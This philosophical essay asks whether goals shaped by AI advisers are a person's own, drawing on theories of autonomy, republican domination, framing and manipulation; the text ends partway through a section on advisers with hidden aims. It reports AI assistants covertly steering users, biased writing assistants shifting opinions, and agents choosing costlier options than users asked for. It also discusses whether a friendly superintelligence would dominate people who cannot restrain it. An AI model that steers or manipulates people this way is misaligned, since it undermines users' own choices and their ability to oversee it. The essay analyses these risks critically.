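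Frankfurt appears to have accepted that there is no difference to explain. In 1971 he had already considered a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately made an addict. He thought both might be fully responsible when the addict took the drug, though neither was solely responsible. Similarly, if two people who didn't know about each other pressed two switches at the same moment, and either switch would turn on a light, each would be fully responsible for its coming on. So Joan could be fully responsible for leaving her job even if a developer who gave the assistant its lean was too. This is a good account of who must answer for the decision, but it is less convincing about whose values the decision expresses, because the dean chose Beth's values.

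### How the goal arose

The obvious alternative is to look at a goal's history. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. His full conditions, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), also require that the lack of resistance is not explained by anything that inhibits self-reflection, and that the person's reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

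By this test, Joan's ambition is hers if the lean was open and she understood the explanation and carried on. If the lean was discoverable or hidden, the answer depends on what she would have done if she had known. The ambition is still hers if she would have shrugged, as she might on hearing that a careers adviser used to run a business, but not if she would have switched the assistant off.

Christman later changed the test. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) describes the 2009 version, in which we imagine the person reflecting on her goal now, under various conditions and in light of how it arose. Reflection would alienate her from the goal if she would then feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. The goal is hers if reflection would not alienate her from it, nothing distorts that reflection, and she is competent to act on the goal.

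The two versions can give different results for Joan. In March she wanted to teach, and would have switched off an assistant that was nudging her towards business. By September she has come to admire founders for their skill at winning people over, and if she learned about the nudging she might laugh and thank the assistant. Her goal then fails the 1991 test and passes the 2009 one. Weimer raises this problem for the later version, because it relies on the response of the person's present mind, and Beth's is the same as Ann's. Christman could say that the brainwashing distorts Beth's reflection, but it is hard to explain why it counts as a distortion without going back to how she got her values, which the new test was meant to handle differently.

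The earlier version also has a problem. A pianist might have resisted her teacher's harsh methods throughout her childhood and now love playing, and it would be odd to tell her that this love is not her own.

Quante objects that "alienation" can mean too little or too much. Joan might feel a bit uneasy when she learns of the lean and go ahead anyway. If mild unease is enough to disqualify a goal, hardly anyone's goals will pass, since most people have mixed feelings about their lives. But almost any goal will pass if she has to reject it so deeply that her sense of who she is breaks up. Quante would rather treat people as autonomous by default and then consider specific challenges. That seems sensible in Joan's case, and a lean she had no way of discovering is a reasonable ground for a challenge.

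Mele's own account gives less weight to what she would have thought. As Weimer explains it, a person is compelled to have a value if, roughly, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, and as a result she cannot in practice get rid of it. Beth's case is meant to meet both conditions. Joan's assistant gave her arguments that she could weigh, so even a hidden lean did not bypass her judgment completely. She may also be able to change her mind, for example if a few weeks of helping in a school would revive her wish to teach.

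Mele also used an example to show that a good history is not enough. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the desire. She chose to develop it, but it is no longer under her control. Joan could be in a milder version of this position if she had picked an assistant with an open lean to build up her confidence, decided two years later that teaching would be better, and couldn't get rid of the ambition.

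### Goals that fit what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to argue that people often stop wanting what they think they can't have, without noticing that this is why. He called the results *adaptive preferences* and distinguished them from tastes that people deliberately cultivate to suit their circumstances. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the missing option comes back.

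Suppose the assistant wrongly tells Joan that her degree doesn't qualify her for teacher training. Within a few weeks she is telling her friends that teaching is repetitive, even though the assistant may never have praised business. If a college offered her a place tomorrow, she might want it as much as ever. The same thing could happen if the assistant favoured neither career and told her the truth, for example that the only course nearby had closed. Lukes's third kind of power has a similar effect, but Elster thought people could produce it in themselves without anybody exercising power over them.

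### Where the accounts disagree

In the case with no lean, all these accounts treat the company as Joan's goal, except possibly Elster's. The table shows the other three cases, assuming she still thinks the company is best after a month away from the assistant.

| Account | Open lean | Discoverable lean | Hidden lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Watson | Hers | Hers | Hers |
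| Dworkin | Probably hers | Doubtful | Probably not hers |
| Christman, 1991 | Hers | Hers if she would have carried on had she known | Hers if she would have carried on had she known |
| Christman, 2009 | Hers | Hers if learning of it now would not alienate her | Hers if learning of it now would not alienate her |
| Mele | Hers if she can still give it up | Hers unless it bypassed her judgment and left her stuck | Hers unless it bypassed her judgment and left her stuck |
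| Elster | Depends on why she gave up teaching | Depends on why she gave up teaching | Depends on why she gave up teaching |

For Christman, it makes no difference whether Joan could have discovered the lean, because the test is what she would have thought of it. It does make a difference to blame. If one question would have revealed the lean and she never asked, she is a little like the official who approved a plan without checking what lay behind it. (Whether the lean amounts to manipulation is a further matter.)

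The most general objection to the historical accounts is that nobody's values are free of hidden influence. Joan may have wanted to teach because an aunt told wonderful stories about her pupils and left out the marking, so the aunt's account had a hidden slant too. If such a slant means that the company isn't Joan's goal, then teaching seems never to have been her goal either, and she may have none left. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers of autonomy have mostly tried to show that social ties are compatible with deciding one's own course.

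The objection works against anyone who demands that goals be free of outside influence, but neither Christman nor Mele demands this. Joan would probably not have minded her aunt's stories, and they did not leave her unable to want anything else. Nor is teaching her real goal simply because she had it first. An assistant, unlike an aunt, can push millions of people in the same direction. That is a good reason for the public to worry, but it doesn't make the ambition any less Joan's.

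### Being able to notice a change

A more modest requirement is that people be able to notice when their values change. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that someone can judge whether a change fits her deepest commitments only if she could, at least in principle, become aware of it. Joan knows she used to want to teach, so her new goal passes this test even if the lean was hidden. But she may not know that she has also come to care more about money and less about seeing the same pupils every day. If she has no way to notice those smaller changes, she can't assess them, and they may be what makes the company attractive to her.

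Some evidence suggests that people miss such influence. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased toward one side. They were more likely than a control group to take the model's side, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it went against it. But an opinion about social media is much easier to shift than a plan for one's life. Joan also had six months in which her friends could ask what had happened to the teaching.

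For Buijsman and colleagues, autonomy requires both authentic values and skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgments in a particular field. People can see when a shovel is broken, and a radiologist can see when a patient fails to hold his breath during a scan. AI systems seldom show such signs of a problem, so their users find it hard to tell when to rely on them and when to stop and think. If the assistant badly overestimates how many schools will buy the kits, Joan may make a decision that does nothing to achieve her goal, even if the goal is entirely her own.

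Relying on AI for a long time can also erode competence. In a study that Buijsman and colleagues cite, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and were less able to do tasks unaided. This would affect Joan's goals as well as her plans, because if she can no longer compare two careers without the assistant, she will find it harder to reconsider the one she has chosen.

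Buijsman and colleagues think that lost skills are easier to restore than altered values, since someone whose values have changed may not want the old ones back. They suggest *positive friction*, design that slows people down enough to reflect. For example, the assistant might ask Joan each month to write down what she wants and why before it gives any view. They accept that such measures need more testing. They also suggest systems that adapt to each user's values, but it isn't clear how this would help Joan. An assistant adapted to her values in March might have kept her from outgrowing them, and one that kept adjusting might have followed a change it had caused.

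### Choices that an assistant cannot settle

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that for some choices there is no fact about which option suits a person better. If Joan's choice is one of these, the assistant's influence can't be made less worrying by its being right that she is better suited to business. Villiger's argument applies even to an AI that is unbiased and draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist, because he assumes both.

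In an easy choice, a person can in principle work out which option has the highest expected value. AI can help by finding options, improving her probability estimates and prompting her to think about what she values. But in a hard choice, Villiger holds, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, two options can be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equal. If teaching and business were exactly equal for Joan, an extra £500 a year for teachers would make teaching the better choice. If it wouldn't, and neither career is better to begin with, they are probably on a par.

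Chang thinks that people can either drift into one of two such options or commit to it. Committing creates a new reason by making some feature of the option one's own. In Villiger's example, someone choosing between medicine and philosophy might decide to be a person who takes responsibility for others' well-being. An AI could prompt her to think about this, or produce a sentence in which she recognizes a reason and adopts it. Villiger considers the reason hers in both cases. But if she asked the AI which career to choose and committed to whatever it replied, she would not have adopted any reason.

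If the two careers were on a par, Joan could commit to either, so an assistant that told her the company was the better choice would mislead her. The assistant might not be able to tell that they were on a par, because someone who commits to tennis over football will pick tennis next time, just as if she had always preferred it. A lean in the assistant's advice is also likely to have the most effect in choices like this, where her existing values don't favour either side and so wouldn't make the result look like a mistake.

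Some choices are also *transformative*. The philosopher L. A. Paul's main example is having a first child. People can't know beforehand what it will be like for them, and it may change what they care about. Founding a company might be partly similar. Villiger argues that an AI can predict how much Joan would value being a founder only from what people like her have valued, which isn't the same as her own values, or from things she has said and done, none of which concern an experience she hasn't had. Even a perfectly accurate forecast wouldn't settle how she should weigh what she wants now against what she would come to want as a founder. Forecasts could still correct her factual mistakes, such as the belief that founders spend most of their time on design.

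Such a forecast is also hard to check afterwards. Villiger points out that a film recommender can become more accurate by learning what people like or by changing what they like, since people tend to grow fonder of what they see often. Suppose the assistant predicted in the first month that Joan would enjoy business, and then kept telling her stories about founders. If she enjoys it, the prediction was correct, but that doesn't show whether the assistant had understood her or changed her.

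## The view that even a benevolent AI dominates the people it guides

Republican political theorists, who take their name from the ancient Roman republic and have no link to any modern party, hold that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if they never do. To find out whether Joan's ambition is her own, these theorists would look first at what the assistant could have done, whereas one would normally look at what it did during those six months.

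### The kind master

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces this idea to the Roman contrast between a slave, who depended on a master's will, and a free person, who did not. A kind master might let his slaves do almost anything they liked, but they were still slaves because they could do it only while he allowed it. Pettit calls this condition *domination* and thinks of freedom as its absence. His modern example is an employer who could fire people for their political opinions but lets them speak as they wish.

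Under Pettit's 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary in this sense if it depends only on the will of whoever interferes, and nothing forces them to respect the interests of the people affected as those people see them. It need not be random or unreasonable. Pettit later preferred the word "uncontrolled", meaning that the person interfered with does not control the interference. A tax law interferes with everyone, but it need not dominate them if they share control over it on equal terms.

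Pettit thinks domination matters most when it affects *basic liberties*, such as managing one's own affairs, moving home or entering contracts. He judges whether people are secure enough in these by the *eyeball test*, which requires that they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. The test concerns reasons, not feelings, because a timid person may fear someone who has no power over her, and people can be dominated without knowing it. This is important for AI, since hardly anyone feels deference toward an app, and the absence of that feeling does not rule out domination.

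### Sparrow's argument

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if computers took control, people would be lucky to end up as their pets. Many who worry about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, have tried to work out how to make it friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even if they succeeded, people would not be free. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in steps, which come to roughly this:

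1. Freedom is something we ought to want.
2. If so, we should not want anything that dominates us to exist.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The first three premises come from Pettit's theory, and Sparrow concentrates on the fourth. He argues that a friendly AI that interfered only in our interests would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. He thinks an AI that asked people what they wanted and then did it would meet only half of what freedom requires, because power must be "hostage to reason". Rulers have to listen to reasons, and the people must also be able to stop rulers who fail to convince them. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but most people who worry about superintelligence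 assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power.

Sparrow admits that an AI certain never to want to harm anyone pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He still thinks it would dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. Only an AI incapable of wanting to harm us would leave us free, and he doubts that anyone could build one, or that it would count as a genuine agent. He concludes that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do it at all.

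### Freedom and God

Luck points out that the same premises seem to show that we should not want God to exist. God, as many philosophers describe him, is perfectly good and knows what is best for everyone. But people can't control him or remove him from power, and they could hardly look him in the eye as equals. Many people want God to exist, including some who don't believe he does. If they accept Sparrow's argument, they should apparently hope they are wrong about what they want.

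They could escape by finding a difference between God and a friendly AI that makes the fourth premise true only of the AI. Luck examines each of Sparrow's reasons and finds that they all apply to God as well. Luck therefore rejects the first premise and says we should want to be *optimally* free, meaning as free as possible while leaving room for someone to stop us when that would be right.

Luck asks us to imagine that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilization that might become a rival. In one future, a friendly AI can't act against our interests, so the attack goes ahead. In another, the AI prevents the attack. The second future is surely better, although the AI in it dominates us. Luck also mentions that parents have a good deal of unchecked power over their children and arguably need it to care for them well.

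A republican could reply that people can arrange in advance for someone to restrain them. Pettit gives the example of an alcoholic who is grateful to a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. This doesn't fully answer Luck, though. If humanity could cancel the arrangement, it would do so as soon as it wanted to attack, and if it couldn't, the AI would be its master. So freedom from domination sometimes conflicts with preventing something terrible, and it is hard to believe that freedom should always take priority.

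But this doesn't show that anyone should accept such a master. Children grow up, and courts can take them away from cruel parents, whereas people would have to judge a superintelligence's character correctly before giving it power they could never take back. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent, and claims only that if it were, the loss of freedom might not be bad.

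### Does a shortlist interfere?

Domination doesn't require overwhelming power. Pettit notes that a mugger can dominate a passer-by for a moment even if he has little power in general. The same could be true of the official's AI, which is nothing like a superintelligence, since the city could cancel the contract.

On his account, interfering in a choice means removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. He counts agenda-setting as removing options, and manipulating how someone perceives an option as misrepresenting it. These categories cover most of what an AI could do to the official. It could leave out every plan that removes parking, or describe a plan so that its benefits look smaller than they are. Bachrach and Baratz's definition of power would exclude both, since neither involves a threat.

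Capasso, in *Manipulation as digital invasion*, applies Pettit's theory to digital "nudges", features of a screen or website that steer people without forbidding anything. She argues that true statements can misrepresent a situation, for instance when someone narrows a person's options without explaining why. By that standard, a shortlist of four accurately described plans could still interfere with the official's choice.

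However, Pettit thinks that interference has to be something an agent does knowingly. Suppose the AI leaves out the parking plans only because it learned from timid councils, and nobody is aware of this. Then nobody may have interfered with the official, even though the effect on her choice is the same as if someone had.

She could still be dominated, because domination depends on what others are able to do. If the developer could change the AI's priorities whenever it liked, and neither she nor anyone else could prevent this, the developer has the power Pettit describes, whether or not the present list is biased. The same applies to Joan's four cases, which differed in whether her assistant had a lean and whether she could have found out about it. If the company was free to introduce a lean at any time, Pettit would give the same answer in all four, because even a perfectly even-handed assistant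 would be like the kind master.

Pettit can argue that not every adviser who could mislead someone dominates them, because a power to interfere dominates only if its holder can use it more or less at will. Joan's aunt could have lied to her about teaching, but Joan could have asked other teachers, so the aunt would have risked being found out and losing Joan's trust. A company that slightly changed which stories its assistant told might face no such risk.

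### The system or its developer

Joan might also wonder who dominates her, the assistant or the company behind it. Pettit's standard for an agent is much like the one he and Christian List applied to groups, and many AI systems arguably meet it. But he also requires a dominating agent to be aware of its power to interfere, and it is much less clear whether an AI is aware of anything in the relevant sense.

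The company is an easier case. Pettit includes corporations among the agents that can dominate people, and a company that regularly retrains its assistant already has the power to change the advice people get, and knows it. Pettit distinguishes a power that an existing agent has from the mere possibility that some agent will acquire one. A less scrupulous firm might buy the company next year, which is a reason to worry, but that firm does not dominate Joan yet.

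Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) makes a similar argument about advertising and social media. He describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements don't spoil the surprise. The man has changed his behaviour to suit an algorithm he can't control, even though nobody has stopped him from doing anything. Hamilton thinks that both algorithms and the executives who direct them have this kind of power. He notes that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram disagree. They think that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will, and that government by algorithm might even reduce domination. But they too want citizens to have influence over the people in charge, since an algorithm could otherwise pass on the will of its creators.

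Hamilton also accepts that some research has eased fears about social media making people more extreme. He says this doesn't matter, because platforms have the power to influence people whether or not they use it. But his argument works only if platforms have that power, and they have little of it if changing what people see would hardly affect what they think. So republicans can ignore how likely a company is to steer its users, but they still need evidence that it would succeed if it tried.

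The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit's paper answers, thinks republicans have misidentified the complaint and that people really object to ranking below another person. A company isn't a person in the relevant sense, so Joan couldn't be its inferior, though she might be the inferior of those who run it. Kolodny's view may explain why few people feel humiliated by relying on an assistant. But it would also mean that if an executive was sincerely embarrassed by his power over Joan and never used it, he might not wrong her. Pettit thinks she would still have good reason to want that power removed.

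### Options that fall away

People might also lose control over their lives without anyone having a master's power over them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this could happen even with AI that does what people intend. Such an AI tries to recommend whatever a person will approve of, which it can do by finding good answers to difficult problems or by making the person's wants simpler and easier to predict. They think the second will often be easier, and that people may not notice, because they can feel in control when they aren't.

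They illustrate this with three simulations in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions. In the first, the actions pay 1, 4, 10 and 100 points, with chances of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%. Each is worth 1 point on average, and the person chooses among them at random. An AI watches 10,000 choices and updates its estimate of each action's value after every result. It should rate them equally, but on average it rates the four actions best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, because luck distorts its estimates. A single win of 100 points raises the estimate for the last action to about 10, and it takes 22 failures in a row to bring it back below 1.

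The second simulation has no AI. The value the person places on each action drifts at random, and after 10,000 steps she has chosen all four about equally often. In the third, an AI recommends the action it expects her to value most, and each recommendation also makes that action slightly more valuable to her. This nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet she ends up choosing one action almost all the time.

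Such a small nudge can have a large effect because random changes mostly cancel out, while changes in one direction add up:

typical random drift after n steps ∝ √n

total effect of a constant nudge after n steps ∝ n

With 100 times as many steps, the drift is typically ten times as large and the effect of the nudge is 100 times as large.

Some of the assumptions make the AI look as harmless as possible. It is truthful, knows exactly what the person values and has no aims of its own. But the result depends heavily on other assumptions. The simulation simply assumes that recommendations change what the person values. The other influences on her are random, so nothing consistently counters the AI's, as Joan's friends might by asking what happened to teaching. She also never gets bored or hears about a fifth action. The result shows how a weak influence could build up, but it gives no reason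 to think real assistants have that influence.

Mitelut and colleagues also tried an AI that knew only the person's original values and never updated them. The person's choices still narrowed, but more slowly. They stayed more varied when the researchers set a firm limit on how far the AI could change the value of any action, though the researchers admit this result is trivial. They propose that AI systems separately assess how each recommendation would affect people's future goals, with a penalty for lost goals.

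They borrow the term "non-domination" from Pettit but use it to mean having several valuable goals to choose from. For Pettit, the number of options doesn't settle who controls them. A slave with a kind master may have many options, and someone with no master may have interests that have narrowed, perhaps like those of Elster's fox. But both concerns apply if a company can choose the direction of the nudge. It might then have considerable power over someone's life, even though its influence on any one choice was too small to notice.

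### What would satisfy Pettit

Joan could stop using her assistant and talk to a careers adviser. If that is easy, the company has little power over her. Hamilton argues that leaving is often not easy, because people need many of these systems for work. Leaving also doesn't protect them from the systems' effects on everyone else. A person who deletes her social media accounts still lives under the politicians other users elect.

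Being able to switch to a rival assistant may not help much, since a servant who can change masters still has a master. It would help if companies were too afraid of losing customers to steer them. Pettit accepts that social pressure can sometimes restrain the powerful well enough without the law. But customers can punish only the steering they can detect, so this restraint depends on someone being able to inspect the system.

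Inspection alone isn't enough either, because it might only let people watch what a company does to them. Capasso argues that people's ability to check and counteract the influence matters more. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt, 2017) argues that governments can nudge people without subjecting them to an alien will if the nudging is suitably transparent and democratically controlled.

Hamilton welcomes the controls that companies have begun to offer, such as a button for hiding unwanted posts, and wants companies to explain their recommendations and make them easier to override. These controls are useful, but if a company can withdraw them whenever it likes, its users have more latitude while remaining under its power. Pettit makes a similar point about Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Even if her husband Torvald were entirely well-meaning, he would still dominate her, because the law gives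 him power over her. A company's promise to treat its users well would likewise leave its power over them in place.

The remedy closest to Pettit's own theory is a legal right to contest what the system does. Joan would need to be able to complain to an independent body that could investigate the assistant and make the company change it. She needn't win every time. Pettit suggests a "tough-luck test" for government decisions. A decision passes if the people it went against have good reason to think this was bad luck and not because the authorities were hostile to them. A similar test could apply to the road plans. A resident whose favourite plan was left off the list could accept this as bad luck if the AI had followed public rules that the city's voters could change, and would have excluded the plan no matter who ran the company.

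The residents may have a stronger claim to this remedy than the official. Choosing a plan for the city is part of her job, not one of her basic liberties. If a company can shape her options unchecked, it gains a power over public decisions that the residents never gave it. Hamilton adds that one country's laws may not be enough to control multinational companies, and he wants international bodies to do so.

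Any body strong enough to control these companies might seem to become a new master. Simpson (2017) raises this problem for government in general in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, arguing that a people able to resist its rulers must also be able to dominate any individual. Pettit replies that citizens who check a government act as a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting and going to court, and have no plan for persecuting one person. Similarly, following the rules of the road lets drivers avoid collisions but doesn't enable them to organize attacks on cyclists. The reply works less well for a permanent regulator with its own staff and goals, which would need courts and voters to restrain it.

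These remedies also assume that people can understand what they are contesting. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a formal right to override an AI is of little use to people who can't exercise it in practice. Legislators can restrain an independent central bank because they can follow what it does and change its mandate. If an AI were so far beyond its overseers that they couldn't tell a good decision from a bad one, reforming the institutions around it might not help. The official's case is different because engineers and rival systems could examine her list and look for omissions. Whether she is free of domination depends on whether the city gives anyone the authority to do that and to act on what they find.

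## When shaping a choice becomes manipulation

Any shortlist the official receives has to put one plan first and describe each plan, so some shaping is unavoidable. If all such shaping takes part of the decision away from her, she can never fully make it herself, whoever supplies the list. We need a way to tell which shaping does this if only some of it does.

### The same facts in different words

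In a classic demonstration of how much wording can matter, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and otherwise all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme, although only the wording had changed.

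Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that a gain or loss of n lives feels as large as √n:

described as lives saved: √200 ≈ 14.1, against ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2

described as deaths: −√400 = −20, against ⅔ × −√600 ≈ −16.3

The certain programme wins the first comparison and loses the second. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.)

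If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording. It is hard to say which wording brought out what those students really wanted. The official could easily be in the same position. If 30 people die on the city's roads each year and a plan would certainly save ten of them, the AI can write that the plan saves ten lives or that 20 people will still die.

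But framing can also help people. Tversky and Kahneman asked another group to make two choices together, one between a sure $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% did the opposite. Yet the opposite pair has the same odds and leaves people $10 better off whether they win or lose. When the researchers added up the amounts and showed the two combinations to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. An AI that did these sums for someone would shape her choice but would hardly take it away from her.

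### Are nudges unavoidable?

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008) turned such findings into a political programme. The *nudges* they recommended, like the digital ones on websites, don't forbid any option or make it much more expensive. For example, a cafeteria might put the salad in front of the lasagne. Thaler and Sunstein argued that some *choice architecture*, the arrangement within which people choose, is unavoidable, since the cafeteria has to put something in front.

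*The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) gives the example of a pension plan. An employer can enrol everyone who doesn't opt out, or only those who opt in. Either way, the default influences people who never look at the form. The employer could instead make everyone answer, but that takes up their time, and the order of the answers might still influence them.

Koralus nevertheless thinks Sunstein went too far when he later stated that "both choice architecture and nudges are inevitable." Many changes of wording have no reliable effect, and some well-known effects shrink with experience. He cites one analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. He also argues that a choice can have a structure without an architect. Many old cities grew without a planner, and calling their layout "urban planning" would stretch the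 term.

That is a fair reply about customs and traditions, but an AI's shortlist is more like a new town, because a company trained the system and could change how it orders and describes plans. The company could have it shuffle the four plans, or state both how many people each plan would save and how many would still die. But shuffling would hide which plan the AI ranks highest, and the official may want to know that.

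Thaler and Sunstein seem right that an AI has to present the plans somehow, but this doesn't justify any particular way of presenting them. Sunstein himself holds that officials should be open about their nudges and avoid manipulation, so we still need to say what manipulation is.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Suppose the AI favours lower speed limits and lists that plan first, and everything it writes about the four plans is true. (Choosing which true facts to include raises separate problems.) Whether the list is manipulative depends on which of three accounts of manipulation we use.

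Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. A manipulator exploits weak points in how people decide, without their understanding what is influencing them. By this definition, the AI manipulates the official if it lists speed limits first and leaves the order unexplained because hurried readers tend to pick the first item, but not if it openly marks speed limits as its preferred option.

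One difficulty for the hidden-influence account is that people can manipulate each other openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* imagines Irving trying to get Tonya to do something by nagging her, or by making it clear that he will sulk if she refuses. Tonya can see what he is doing. Another difficulty is that revealing an influence may not weaken it. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people used writing assistants with biased suggestions. Their opinions moved towards the bias even when the researchers had warned them about it. On the hidden-influence account, a warning could mean that the influence no longer counted as manipulation, even if it moved people's opinions just as far.

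*Interpersonal Manipulation* summarizes Robert Noggle's account of manipulation as a kind of trickery, an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator regards as the norms of belief, desire or emotion. An AI would be manipulating the official if it dwelt on one horrible crash to make her more afraid of a junction than it thought the figures justified. Listing speed limits first would be manipulative if the AI expected the order to make her give that plan more weight than it deserved. If the AI listed the plan first because it judged it the best, the order would not be manipulative, even if the AI was wrong and she never learned the reason for the order.

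This standard fits the idea that an honest mistake isn't manipulation, but it is hard to apply to AI. We may not know whether a system regards anything as a norm, and a system that learned to put popular plans first might mislead people without anyone wanting it to. The philosopher Michael Klenk has proposed a looser standard, on which manipulators use whatever works without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons. That would cover an AI whose developers trained it only to get its plans approved.

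On the third account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. If the official's eye lands on the first plan and stays there, the order bypasses her reason. If she takes the order as advice from a system with a good record, it gives her a reason, though perhaps a weak one. The same list could therefore manipulate one reader and inform another. But some manipulation works only because people reason. Suppose the AI knows that the official admires the mayor of a nearby city, and it truthfully mentions that he chose speed limits, although it considers his choice irrelevant. The remark affects her only if she infers from his choice that the plan must be good.

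Under all three accounts, an AI that marked the plan it favoured and gave its real reasons would not be manipulating the official. This is close to what Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. The accounts differ over the unmarked list, where Noggle's seems best for judging whether the AI or its developer did something wrong. But it does not reliably show whether the decision is still the official's, because a frame can influence her as much as a trick even if nobody meant it to mislead.

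### Nudges that adapt to each person

The salad stays in front of the lasagne for every customer. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung described a more powerful kind of nudge, the *hypernudge*, in which software uses data about each person and continually adjusts to what that person does and what it learns from everyone else. A hypernudging AI might notice that the official always rejects plans that provoke complaints, and start describing the plans it disfavours by the complaints they could cause.

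AI agents may adapt in this way without being told to. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) reports 325,000 tests of 13 agents that chose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes for a user. Given the same request, eight of the agents systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users. An agent could infer a user's wealth from emails unrelated to the task. Wealthier people may often want a more comfortable flight, so some of this could be good service. But some agents still did it when the user had asked for the cheapest option, which is much harder to defend.

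Hiding data gave only partial protection. When Mireshghallah hid financial details from the agents, most of the difference disappeared, but hiding other details left it unchanged or increased it, by up to 40% for insurance.

Sunstein has suggested that personalization could improve nudges. Warning labels on sugary drinks, for instance, have little effect on people who lack self-control and annoy people who don't need them, so an AI could show the labels only to people they would help. Koralus replies that hardly anyone would buy an assistant that showed them warnings they disliked, so the plan makes sense only if somebody else controls the assistant. He also thinks it is harder to hold anyone accountable for personalized nudges. If everyone sees a different label, people can't compare what they saw and object together.

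This is a strong objection to leaving detection to users. But researchers can still make the comparison, as Mireshghallah did by sending identical requests on behalf of different people.

### Questions in place of nudges

Koralus thinks AI presents people with a dilemma. Life is becoming so complicated that people who refuse AI's help may be unable to act effectively. But if they let AI frame most of their choices, their priorities will come less and less from themselves. He calls this "autocomplete for life". He also fears they will stop learning. Similarly, workers with guaranteed pensions had little reason to plan for retirement, which probably left them less prepared when employers withdrew the guarantees.

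He proposes an AI that asks questions instead of steering. He argues that a question can change someone's mind while leaving the new opinion her own, even if somebody else thought of the question. This depends on whether the question helps her towards what he calls *erotetic equilibrium* (from the Greek for questioning), in which her judgment would stay the same whichever relevant questions she considered. In one of his examples, a hungry man in a hurry would normally order fish and vegetables. A delivery app shows him what is most popular nearby, and he orders that for fear of missing out. Since he wouldn't defend that reason if anyone asked, the app has interfered with his choice even though it removed nothing from the menu.

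This gives a useful test for the disease problem. A student who likes the first programme because it saves 200 people can ask how many would die. If she then changes her mind, the wording had partly determined her choice. The AI could likewise ask the official whether she would give up parking spaces to save more lives, which would lead her to the plans it had left out.

But someone has to choose the questions. An AI that never mentions parking would leave the same gap as a list without parking plans. Koralus recognizes that questions can manipulate too, and requires the AI itself to seek the truth. It would work like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions but lets them reach different conclusions. The questions would come from communities that study a subject, and users could choose which communities to draw on. That would help the official, because traffic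 engineers and residents know of questions that she and the AI's developer might not think to ask.

She may not want to answer them. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* proposes a similar assistant, which would talk with people about what they want to want, much as Frankfurt's theory suggests, but it expresses doubt that anyone would put up with regular interrogation. Koralus wants the AI to require little effort, and accepts that people can't consider every question. Whoever decides which questions are worth her time still shapes the choice, so some of his dilemma remains. He offers a design for such an AI but doesn't test one.

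### Advisers with hidden aims

In September 2026 Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published an experiment on covert steering in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 participants rated their options before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some were choosing a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, and others were deciding how to handle a personal problem, such as a fight with a close friend. Each participant had four options, and the researchers had designed one to be the best.

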